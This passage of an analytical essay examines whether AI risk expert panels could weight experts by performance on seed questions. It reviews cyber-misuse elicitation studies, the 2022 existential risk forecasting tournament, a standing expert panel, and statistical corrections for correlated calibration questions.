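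Flood experts get regular feedback on water levels but almost none on dike failures. The chance of seeing no breach in fifty years would be 61% if the yearly chance of a breach were 1 in 100, and 95% if it were 1 in 1,000. A career without a breach is therefore weak evidence about which figure is closer to the truth. The nuclear panels had a similar problem, since experiments can test how particles settle but not the full consequences of a major accident.

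Unusually, the Montserrat scientists kept learning the answers to their own target questions. After a few years, those questions would have made much better seed questions than one about the cost of an old evacuation. Using them would have required the yes-or-no version of the model, which analysts have rarely tried.

Security experts see far more attacks than volcanologists see eruptions, but they get less reliable feedback on their judgments. Some break-ins go unnoticed, and victims have reasons to keep quiet about others, so an expert can be wrong for years without finding out. Even a record of accurate judgments becomes a weaker guide to future accuracy when attackers adopt new tools. An analyst weighting experts on AI-enabled attacks would therefore need recent seed questions and have to replace them often.

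## How AI risk studies have combined their experts

Studies of AI risk have borrowed much from expert elicitation, and many follow some form of the Delphi or IDEA procedure, but they seem not to test their experts. A limited search on December 6, 2026, found no study that scored AI experts on seed questions and weighted them by the results. The search could have missed a thesis, an unpublished report, or a study that uses a different name for the method.

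### The nearest cases

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) came closest to using Cooke's model. In the summer of 2018, the researchers asked people at three AI conferences when AI would be able to do various shares of the tasks humans are paid to do. They also asked four "calibration questions" about milestones AI might reach within three years. Two were about driverless cars, one was about the AI company DeepMind, and the fourth depended on the conference. Some people estimated the chance that OpenAI's system would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2, and others estimated the chance that someone would use deepfakes to affect the coming US elections.

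Some of these questions had not resolved when Gruetzemacher and colleagues analyzed the survey, so they didn't score the forecasts. Instead, they looked for experts who had given a probability of 0% or 100%, on the grounds that nobody without inside information can be certain about the future. Of the 157 experts who finished the survey, 41 did so at least once. These 41 did not differ significantly from the others in their median dates for any of the five main scenarios, but the width of their ranges did differ significantly in the two most extreme scenarios, in which AI can do 99% of human tasks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues called the results inconclusive, and the calibration questions did not affect anyone's weight in the combined forecasts.

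This check tested for only one bad habit, and an expert who gave 99% to everything would have passed it. The deadlines have since gone by, so anyone with the data could now score the forecasts properly. But four questions are too few to weight the experts by their scores, and two of the four are about driverless cars, so a single misjudgment about those would count twice.

An earlier survey of AI researchers, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), offers more test questions. Its respondents expected AI to reach many specific milestones within a decade, and the paper notes that the outcomes would be evidence of how reliable individual experts are. That decade is now ending, but the search found nobody who had used the outcomes to weight the respondents.

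Two other papers do use Cooke's weights, but not for human judgments of AI risk. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) uses them to weight security experts, with seed questions such as how many new types of ransomware had appeared in the previous year. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) uses them to weight language models instead of human experts.

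### Four recent panels

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 show how researchers combine expert judgments about AI risk. Two come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (March 2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts how much a language model would help criminals create malware. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues modeled nine kinds of AI-assisted cyber attack and took one of the models to an expert panel. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports a pilot survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The largest of the four, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), is a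 Delphi study with 272 experts.

| Study | People | How the researchers combined answers | Nearest thing to a seed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues, March 2025 | 5 to 7 experts per question | Average | None reported |
| Murray and colleagues, December 2025 | 9 experts | Mixture of the experts' distributions | Practice exercises |
| Halstead and Righetti | 4 to 8 experts and 13 superforecasters per wave | Separate median for each group | None reported |
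| Saeri and colleagues | 34 to 163 experts per risk | Average | None reported |

The March study was a two-hour online workshop. It used five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises that researchers use to test AI models. The fastest human teams had solved the easiest of these five tasks in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware if it had access to a model that could solve that task but nothing harder. The organizers told them that the chance without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters in another study. The workshop used a fast version of the IDEA protocol, in which the experts had seven and a half minutes to read about each task and answer privately, five minutes to discuss it in one of two groups, and two and a half minutes to answer again. Their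 final answers averaged about 28% for the easiest task and 58% for the hardest.

The December panel had nine cybersecurity experts, who gave two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. They estimated how many attackers there would be, how often each would try, how likely an attempt was to succeed, and how much damage a success would do, with a range for each estimate. Murray and colleagues then calculated a distribution of yearly damage for each expert and merged these into a mixture. This mixture is a linear pool, like the classical model's, and its weights were apparently equal. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The panel's clearest results are that the experts differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over probabilities, and that their estimates of AI's effect spread further apart as the AI in the question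 became more capable.

Halstead and Righetti studied worms, which are malicious programs that spread from machine to machine on their own. They invited 33 people. In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, 8 cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters replied. The following winter, 13 superforecasters replied again, but only 4 experts did. The respondents compared a world with no further progress in AI with one in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers overcome the main obstacle to worm attacks, which is building the necessary tools. In the second world, their median estimate of the probability of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was about three times as high. Their median estimate of total damage for the year was two to five times as high, at tens of billions of dollars.

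Saeri and colleagues asked experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. If companies and governments carried on as they were, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, and highest for AI with dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyber attacks (21.0%). If they took practical, cost-effective precautions, the average was still above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24.

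A single very destructive hurricane can cost more than $100 billion, so "catastrophic" here includes events far too small to threaten humanity. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 figures into a chance that at least one catastrophe happens, because the experts didn't estimate that and the catastrophes are probably linked.

### How far weights could move the results

Murray and colleagues published every anonymous answer from the March workshop, so it is easy to calculate how much weighting the experts could change the combined estimate. Five experts answered the question about the hardest task. The three in one discussion group gave final answers of 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in the other group both answered 38%.

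| Weights | Chance of success | Increase over the 25% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All five experts equal | 58% | 33 points |
| The two discussion groups equal | 55% | 30 points |
| One expert from the lower group gets everything | 38% | 13 points |
| The highest expert gets everything | 75% | 50 points |

If the members of each group share their group's weight equally, and w is the share of the higher group, the combined estimate in percent is:

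P = 38 + 33.7w

With five equally weighted experts, w is 0.6. Moving a tenth of the total weight from one group to the other changes the estimate by about 3.4 percentage points. An optimized cut-off often gives one expert all the weight, so the last two rows of the table are plausible. AI's contribution to the criminals' chance of success could differ almost fourfold depending on which expert that was. On the easiest task, the final answers ran only from 25.5% to 30%, so weights would have made little difference. Weights matter most for the most capable models, which are also the ones a developer or regulator would worry about.

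A seed test might not have settled this disagreement. The higher group thought that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that could solve such hard problems would help them a lot. The lower group thought that isolated exercises are a poor guide to real operations, in which many problems are tangled together. Seed questions about past cyber attacks could show which experts give ranges that are too narrow, but not whether success on exercises predicts success in the real world. For that, an analyst would need seed questions about the link between the two, such as one about the unpublished result of a trial in which people did realistic work with and without a model of known ability.

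The five answers are also less independent than they look. After the first discussion, one expert in the lower group cut an estimate from 75% to 30%. By the fifth task, even the private first answers fell into two clusters, 65% to 75% in one group and 37% to 38% in the other. One expert in the lower group wrote that the discussion had shifted attention from how hard the exercise was to how closely it resembled a real network. The workshop may therefore have produced closer to two independent opinions than five. Performance weights would not fix that, because they are based on each expert's own test answers and don't adjust for the experts' influence on each other.

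The December panel could be even more sensitive to weights, because its model multiplies several estimates together. If one expert's estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts by each attacker, and the damage per success are each three times a colleague's, the resulting yearly loss is 27 times as large. Suppose eight of nine experts expect a loss of $10 million a year and the ninth expects $1 billion. The equally weighted average is $120 million, and the ninth expert supplies $111 million of it. If that person failed a seed test and lost all weight, the average would drop to $10 million. Murray and colleagues also found that their experts differed greatly in how confidently they could assess their own uncertainty. Equal weighting can't account for whose ranges are more reliable.

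Medians are steadier. In the invented example, the median loss is $10 million with or without the ninth expert, but it would stay there even if the ninth expert were the only one who understood the problem. A median can also jump when the panel is very small. With four experts, as in GovAI's second wave, the median is halfway between the two middle answers, and removing any one expert moves it to one of them.

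GovAI's survey raises a further question, which is when to combine the answers. For each class of attacker, from lone amateurs to the most capable states, Halstead and Righetti multiply the probability of being able to launch a worm by the probability of being willing to. If pᵢ is this product for class i, the expected damage from the first attack in a year is:

Expected damage = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₅)] × damage per attack

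The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the five classes attacks. If it is 20%, and an attack would cost $10 billion, the expected damage is $2 billion. Suppose three experts put capability at 10%, 50% and 90%, and willingness at 90%, 50% and 10%. Both medians are 50%, and multiplying them gives 25%. But the experts' own products are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. The December method avoids this discrepancy by calculating each expert's total before combining the experts' answers, as the ice-sheet analysts did in 2018. As a different safeguard, respondents to GovAI's survey also estimated the overall risk directly. The two approaches gave broadly similar results.

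In the Delphi study, very different patterns of opinion could produce the same average. If every expert gave a 21.5% probability to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, weighting the experts would not change the average. If a quarter of them said 65% and the rest said 7%, the average would also be 21.5%, but performance weights could move it almost anywhere between 7% and 65%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so the second pattern may be more realistic. They give a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for this average, which shows how much it might change with a different sample of similar experts but does not measure how far such experts as a group might be from the truth.

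### Who counts under equal weighting

Researchers who weight experts equally must still decide whose answers to include. For the March workshop, Murray and colleagues invited 20 people, and 11 accepted. Two of those could not attend, two had to leave after the first hour, and the researchers discarded the answers of two more, who had misread the question. Discarding someone's answers is equivalent to giving them a weight of zero. The decision was reasonable, but the researchers made it after seeing the answers, not by a rule agreed beforehand.

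In the Delphi study, experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, but the results of Burgman and colleagues suggest that self-declared expertise is an unreliable guide to accuracy. Saeri and colleagues also point out that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialize in.

GovAI's survey made limited use of past performance. The superforecasters had qualified through accurate forecasts of geopolitical events, a subject not closely related to malware. They also made up 13 of the 17 respondents in the second wave, so a combined median would mostly have reflected their views. Halstead and Righetti reported the superforecasters' results separately from those of the other respondents, leaving readers to decide how much weight to give each group.

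### Obstacles to testing the experts

The most obvious obstacle is that experts on both AI and security are scarce and busy. GovAI paid participants about $700 each on average, and half as many experts replied to the second wave as to the first. In the two-hour March workshop, ten seed questions at five minutes each would have taken 50 minutes. Seed questions would have been a heavier burden in the Delphi study, whose experts already had to rate harms in two scenarios, the vulnerability and responsibility of seven kinds of organization or person, and the vulnerability of 14 industries. Ten seed questions for each of the 24 risks would have meant writing 240 questions. Saeri and colleagues had already decided against dividing the risks more finely because that would have overburdened the experts.

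This argument is weaker than it seems when the panel is small. The Great Lakes study had nine experts, the same number as the December panel. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper on the December study's method, says that experts prepare with simple calibration exercises. An analyst who kept the answers would have a rough calibration score for each expert with almost no extra work. General-knowledge exercises would not be suitable, though, so someone would still have to write questions about recent attacks or AI models and check the answers.

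Another obstacle is the lack of a track record. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed forecasts of when AI will do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. They list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. GovAI asked its respondents many questions that depend on a hypothetical test result, so nobody can ever score those answers. But the ice-sheet panels faced the same problem, and the classical model requires known answers only to the seed questions.

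One question in the GovAI survey shows what a useful seed question might look like. It asked when AI would give hackers the help described in the hypothetical scenario. The median answer was 2031 among experts and 2029 among superforecasters. Halstead and Righetti think both dates now look too late, because of the abilities of Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic developed in 2026. They don't think AI has met their exact definition, partly because no version without strong safeguards was publicly available when they wrote. If the survey had included ten such questions with clearer criteria and earlier deadlines, it would already have given some evidence about which respondents to trust.

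Disputed concepts are a more serious problem. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines to outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labor was 2116. Asking about the same concept in different ways can shift the answers by another 10 to 15 years. In the March workshop, participants wanted to know how strong the victim's defenses were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve a task once or every time. Murray and colleagues noticed that participants were working from slightly different assumptions.

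If two experts are answering different questions, giving one of them more weight only changes which question the panel answers. The 2018 ice-sheet panel had to correct the answers of a heavily weighted expert who had answered a different question. Researchers can reduce the problem by having experts sort and explain the key terms aloud before asking them for numbers. But clearer terms would not remove all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organizations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Performance weights could help somewhat with that remaining disagreement.

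Some researchers also have reasons to prefer equal weights. Halstead and Righetti defend medians with the familiar argument that individual errors tend to cancel out in a group. In a footnote, they mention a recent study that points the other way, in which a small number of skilled traders accounted for most of prediction markets' accuracy.

Saeri and colleagues chose specialists over proven forecasters because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalists lack. They accept that the resulting probabilities may be less well calibrated, and they cite evidence that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. They suggest reweighting future samples, but to represent stakeholder groups better rather than to improve calibration. That would suit a study that only describes what experts believe, and in one passage they present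 their averages that way. Elsewhere they argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks. An average can support that argument only if it is a reasonable estimate of the real risk, so the experts' accuracy matters.

### Structured elicitation without the weights

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) had already urged people who study existential risks, such as human extinction or the collapse of civilization, to use structured elicitation more. They reviewed 67 published claims about how likely such events are. About 45% of their sources relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. The usual method for AI was to survey people and take a simple average or median. Beard and colleagues thought that Delphi studies or the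 IDEA protocol would be more rigorous, and that AI was one of the best places to use them.

Researchers have largely followed this advice. Three of the four recent panels used a form of Delphi or IDEA, and Halstead and Righetti suggest a Delphi process for a future version of their survey.

Beard and colleagues did not extend this advice to Cooke's method. They acknowledge that performance weights have outperformed simple averages in several studies, but call the method "not well suited" to existential risk because nobody can test how well a person predicts unprecedented events. They allow that success in predicting short-term AI milestones might indicate how well a person predicts long-term ones, but see no obvious way to find out how the two are related. On their informal scale, weighted methods rate low to medium for rigor, below ordinary surveys, and low for handling uncertainty, ease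 of use and usefulness. Delphi and IDEA rate medium to high for rigor and medium for handling uncertainty and usefulness, though they rate no higher for ease of use.

This assessment is probably too harsh on the classical model. Beard and colleagues describe it as giving more weight to experts whose answers are more often close to the truth, but the calibration score measures whether an expert's ranges accurately reflect how much that expert doesn't know. Overconfidence seems more likely than detailed knowledge to carry over from ordinary questions to unprecedented ones. Bamber and Aspinall's ice-sheet panel also weighted its experts using seed questions, not by how consistent their answers were over two years, as Beard and colleagues suggest. That makes the panel a precedent for using the classical model on a long-term risk that nobody has observed, even if four seed questions were too few.

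The main objection Beard and colleagues raise also applies to the methods they recommend, because nobody can check whether discussion improves estimates of the chance of extinction. The evidence that it helps comes from questions that did resolve, such as the measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, and they are more willing to extend this evidence to existential risk than the evidence for weights. The difference in treatment is partly justified, since discussion can expose a misread question or a missing fact on any subject, while weights depend on skill carrying over from one set of questions to another. That is a good reason to trust the weights less when the seed and target questions are very different. It is a weaker reason not to test the experts at all, because an analyst who has the scores can publish the equally weighted and performance-weighted results side by side and show how much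 the weighting changes them.

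## Whether accuracy on short-term AI questions can supply the weights

Many short-term AI questions could test experts, because organizations regularly publish benchmark scores, the price of using a model, the computing power used in the largest training runs, and the share of companies that have adopted AI. An expert could give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the next figure in each series, and an analyst could score the answers within months. The resulting weights would be useful for long-range questions only if skill at short-term questions carries over to them. The weights would also need to rest on enough independent evidence, and 20 AI questions may provide much less evidence than 20 independent questions would.

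### Choosing questions that resolve in time

Benchmark scores are the easiest to collect, but they soon stop being useful. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score so high that little is left to predict. Test questions also leak into models' training data. A forecasting question about a benchmark therefore needs to resolve within months and use a test on which the best models can still improve.

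Questions about the results of unpublished trials would test a different kind of knowledge than benchmark questions do. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomized trial by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Anyone who expects AI to speed everything up would probably have predicted this result wrongly, so questions about such trials could catch errors that benchmark questions would reward.

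Analysts also have to be careful about using whichever questions happen to have resolved. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less. This question could resolve "yes" in any year but can't resolve "no" until 2040, so any early resolution favors the optimists. Seed questions gathered this way overstate the accuracy of people who expect rapid progress. Analysts can avoid this by choosing questions with fixed dates before anyone answers.

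### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best available test of whether short-run forecasting skill is informative about long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, with 80 experts on AI and other global risks and 89 superforecasters answering 172 questions between them. Participants made individual forecasts, refined them in teams, and could win money for persuasive reasoning.

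The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster said 9% and 1%. The two groups differed most on AI. Avital Morris, writing with the institute, reports that on the most disputed questions, participants disagreed nearly as much at the end of the tournament as at the beginning.

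Nobody can score forecasts for 2100 yet, so the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. These scores are another possible basis for weights. Rose Hadshar, also writing with the institute, compares each group's median AI forecasts with those of the fifth of its members who had the best reciprocal scores. In these forecasts, a catastrophe means that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

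| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts (about 30) | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top fifth of AI experts at predicting others (5) | 3% | 0.24% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters at predicting others (16) | 1.82% | 0.088% |

Relying only on superforecasters is a crude form of performance weighting that gives a weight of one to everyone who qualified and zero to everyone else. The "seed questions" are the mostly geopolitical and economic questions on which they earned that status. Relying on superforecasters instead of the AI experts lowers the estimated risk of extinction from AI about eightfold. Hadshar cautions that there is little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events. An analyst who made the same choice under the classical model would at least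 have to show that the seed questions resembled the target questions.

Weighting people by reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predict others' forecasts, would lower the estimates even more. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the estimated risk of extinction from any cause between the best and worst fifths of each group on this measure. Among superforecasters, the best fifth estimated 0.4% and the worst fifth 7%. Among experts, the estimates were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests that people who understand their opponents' arguments best tend to see less danger.

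There are less flattering explanations for the superforecasters' higher reciprocal scores. Hadshar notes that their advantage came from predicting one another, and that they are a fairly small social group who have often discussed forecasts together. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts. People also tend to assume that others think as they do. This leads to small errors when someone's own view is near the median, but large ones when someone expects a 50% chance of extinction. People with high estimates would then score poorly even if they understood the arguments.

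### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results for the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by September 2025. Participants had underestimated AI on all four outcomes below. The first three are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and the last is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025.

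| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were clearly less surprised, so seed questions drawn from this table would favor the group that gave the higher estimates of AI risk. Selecting people by their record on geopolitics favors the group that gave the lower estimates. Someone could therefore get the answer they wanted by choosing the seed questions, which is a good reason for the interested parties to agree on them first.

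The experts' lead on AI may not reflect knowledge of AI. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts did worse on those questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts also overestimated carbon capture by more than superforecasters did. Somebody who expects all technology to advance quickly would do well on AI and badly on hydrogen, and a test with only AI questions can't distinguish that habit from knowledge of AI.

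Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did much better than members of the public, but did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Which group does better on AI also varies between contests. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters in contests run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt underestimated progress on benchmarks, and experts underestimated it even more.

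The institute then compared each participant's short-run accuracy with that person's estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were close to zero for every risk it examined, and none was statistically significant. This doesn't establish that short-run skill fails to transfer, because the institute could compare only how high or low the risk estimates were, not how accurate they were. The most accurate participants in the short run could still be better judges of long-run risk while disagreeing with one another about it.

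When a near-zero correlation means that accurate and inaccurate forecasters hold the same range of views, weighting many of them by accuracy will leave the average roughly where it was, but giving all the weight to one forecaster could move the result substantially. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on the same tournament, reports that the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. If an optimized cut-off picked one of those experts for short-run accuracy, the resulting estimate could fall almost anywhere in that range or outside it.

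Morris also notes that on many of the questions, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers while disagreeing strongly about the risks those questions were supposed to predict. In a comparison of the participants most and least worried about AI, the two sides also largely agreed on 45 short-run indicators. If both sides expect the same thing in 2030, the outcome can still show who gives sensible ranges, but not which side is right about 2100.

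A survey after the tournament suggests that even if seed questions identified the best judges of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, most of the disagreement over what happens next would remain. Superforecasters who took part had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, while AI experts had put it at 2%, about nine times as high. When told to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 1% and the experts put it at 6%, six times as high. The second question was about human extinction in general, so the comparison isn't exact.

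### The standing panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could provide a much better track record because it lets analysts score the same people repeatedly, which a single survey doesn't allow. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched the panel in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, and planned to question them roughly every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

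The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the results of the eighth round, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. One question concerned METR's estimate of the longest software tasks that AI can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

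This is close to an ideal seed question because it has a number, a date and an independent source. However, someone who answered on May 9 could have known about the new result, unlike someone who answered on April 21. A fair test would have to close before any such announcement or score the answers given before and after it separately.

The panel's forecasts also make it harder to treat superforecasters as a cautious alternative to experts. Rose Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that in the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median date for an "advanced AI" system was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046. In the 2026 panel, both groups gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The definitions differ, so the change in the dates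 is hard to interpret, but the superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than the experts. Selecting the superforecasters would therefore have made the combined date later in the 2022 tournament and earlier in the 2026 panel.

As of the eighth round, the institute had reported the panelists' beliefs but had not scored their accuracy. Once enough questions resolve, an analyst could use one year's answers to set weights and test them on the next year's. That would show whether skill at AI forecasting lasts and carries over to new milestones, but it would provide little evidence about skill at forecasting catastrophe.

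### Are the probabilities good enough to weight?

According to the essay on unreliable probabilities, there are only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic, and all of them fail for extinction caused by AI. The first is to count similar past events, but none are similar enough. The second is to use a trusted model, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones, but nobody has such a model of AI. The third is to appeal to the forecaster's good track record, which is also the basis for performance weights.

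The essay rejects this last appeal partly because skill at one kind of forecasting may not transfer to another. If someone who was very good at predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it. The essay also argues that you can't tell from track records who exaggerates tiny risks. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another does too but never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the essay estimates that each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the better one came out ahead on a logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

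Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, most of which have nothing to do with small risks. In the classical model everyone answers the same seed questions, which removes much of the noise. By the same reasoning, about 100,000 shared questions would be enough on the logarithmic score, or about a thousand if every question was about an event with a true probability below 1%. Even a thousand is far more than any panel could answer, so the objection holds for probabilities of extinction. It is much weaker for risks of 10% or 20%, which 20 or 30 well-chosen questions can at least begin to test.

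Other findings also suggest that people's estimates of very small probabilities are unreliable. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. After the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. The second probability can't be lower, because any year before 2070 is also before 2100. The questions were in different parts of a survey and the figures are medians, which may explain part of the gap, but AI experts' answers showed a larger inconsistency of the same kind, at 15% and 5%.

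The essay concludes that governments shouldn't base policy on these numbers and should avoid policies that restrict AI development. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. The essay's only requirement is that policies help even if the risk is negligible, but the reader would want them to be helpful on balance even if the risk is high. This is a fair reply to the policy conclusion, though it doesn't make the probabilities any more reliable.

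Sarma and colleagues also doubt that short-term skill transfers, but they would keep the forecasts and use them as scenarios. Defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues suggest treating AGI the same way. For that purpose, a combined probability matters less than the range of outcomes that informed people take seriously, so there is little reason to weight the experts.

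Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes replacing the single probability with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. If an expert reports 0.2, 0.8 and 0, and the analyst considers the expert 30% reliable, the analyst multiplies the first two numbers by 0.3, which gives 0.06 and 0.24, and assigns the remaining 0.7 to ignorance.

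The classical model moves weight from an expert who fails the test to the other experts, whereas Lohn's scheme assigns that weight to ignorance. The second approach seems better suited to AI catastrophe, because one expert's overconfidence doesn't make the others better informed. But the 30% in the example is an assumption, and an analyst who wanted to measure reliability instead would still need seed questions.

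The essay accepts that AI milestones can be forecast, and that skill at predicting some milestones is evidence of skill at predicting others. Weights based on short-term AI questions can therefore reasonably influence forecasts of AI capabilities a year or two ahead.

### One surprise counted many times

A single jump in AI capabilities may change the answers to many questions at once. An expert who fails to foresee it will probably give forecasts that are too low for mathematics and reasoning tests, coding, and the length of tasks that AI can complete.

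The calibration score counts those errors as separate evidence. Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions, and three true answers fall just below the expert's median, three fall just above it, and four, all about benchmarks, exceed the expert's 95% quantile. The calibration score is about 0.008, which looks like severe overconfidence. If the four benchmark results had a single cause and counted as one question, the score would be about 0.68.

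Calleo provides a correction for less extreme cases. It starts with where each true answer fell within the expert's distribution, and estimates how strongly those positions move together from one question to the next. From these correlations Calleo calculates a "design effect", D, and divides the number of seed questions by it to get the effective number. In its simplest form, the corrected score is:

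Cal = P(χ²₃ ≥ T/D)

Twenty questions with a design effect of 2 carry as much information as ten independent ones, so the test statistic T is halved. Excalibur has long had a setting that does this, and Aspinall used the same adjustment on Montserrat. Calleo adds a statistical reason for choosing one value over another.

Adding more questions of the same kind does surprisingly little. With the usual three quantiles, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least ρ, the effective number always stays below a ceiling:

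Effective number < 3.684/ρ

The ceiling is about 15 with a correlation of 0.25 and about 7 with 0.5. It also overstates what the questions are worth. If every pair has a correlation of exactly 0.5, then by Calleo's full formula 20 questions are worth about four independent ones, and 100 are worth fewer than five. A correlation of just under 0.2 halves the value of 20 questions.

In the invented panel, halving the effective number gives B some real influence. The table applies the correction to all three experts, with no cut-off, and pools their earlier estimates of the chance of a catastrophe (2% from A, 30% from B and 5% from C).

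| Effective number of seed questions | B's calibration score | Weights of A, B and C | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.006 | 44%, 1%, 55% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 34%, 10%, 56% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 25%, 28%, 47% | 11% |
| Close to 0 | Close to 1 | 17%, 50%, 33% | 17% |

As the amount of evidence falls toward zero, every expert's calibration score approaches 1, so the weights depend almost entirely on the information scores and don't become equal. B, whose ranges are the narrowest and fit the true answers worst, ends up with half the weight, and the pooled probability rises above the 12% that equal weighting gives. An analyst whose AI questions provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones would therefore do better to use equal weights.

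Calleo tested how much this matters by recalculating 45 published studies, with 453 experts and a median of ten seed questions. The original calculation gave 75% of the experts a calibration score below 0.05. With an assumed design effect of 2, that share fell to 53%. More than 5% of the total weight moved between experts in 44% of the studies, and a different expert ranked first in 9%. Even a design effect of 1.25 moved that much weight in 29% of the studies. These are sensitivity tests, because Calleo lacked the information to estimate the real design effect in most of the studies.

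Calleo estimated the effective number of independent seed questions in three studies that had asked about the same kinds of quantities in several regions and periods. Two were about political violence and conflict, and one was about oil and economic growth. Their 21, 18 and 20 seed questions were equivalent to about 11, 13 and 11 independent ones, respectively. The estimates depend heavily on how the analyst defines similar questions, and for the 21 questions they ranged from about 8 to 15. AI benchmarks have at least as obvious a common cause as these topics, so it would be optimistic to assume that 20 of them are equivalent to more than ten independent ones.

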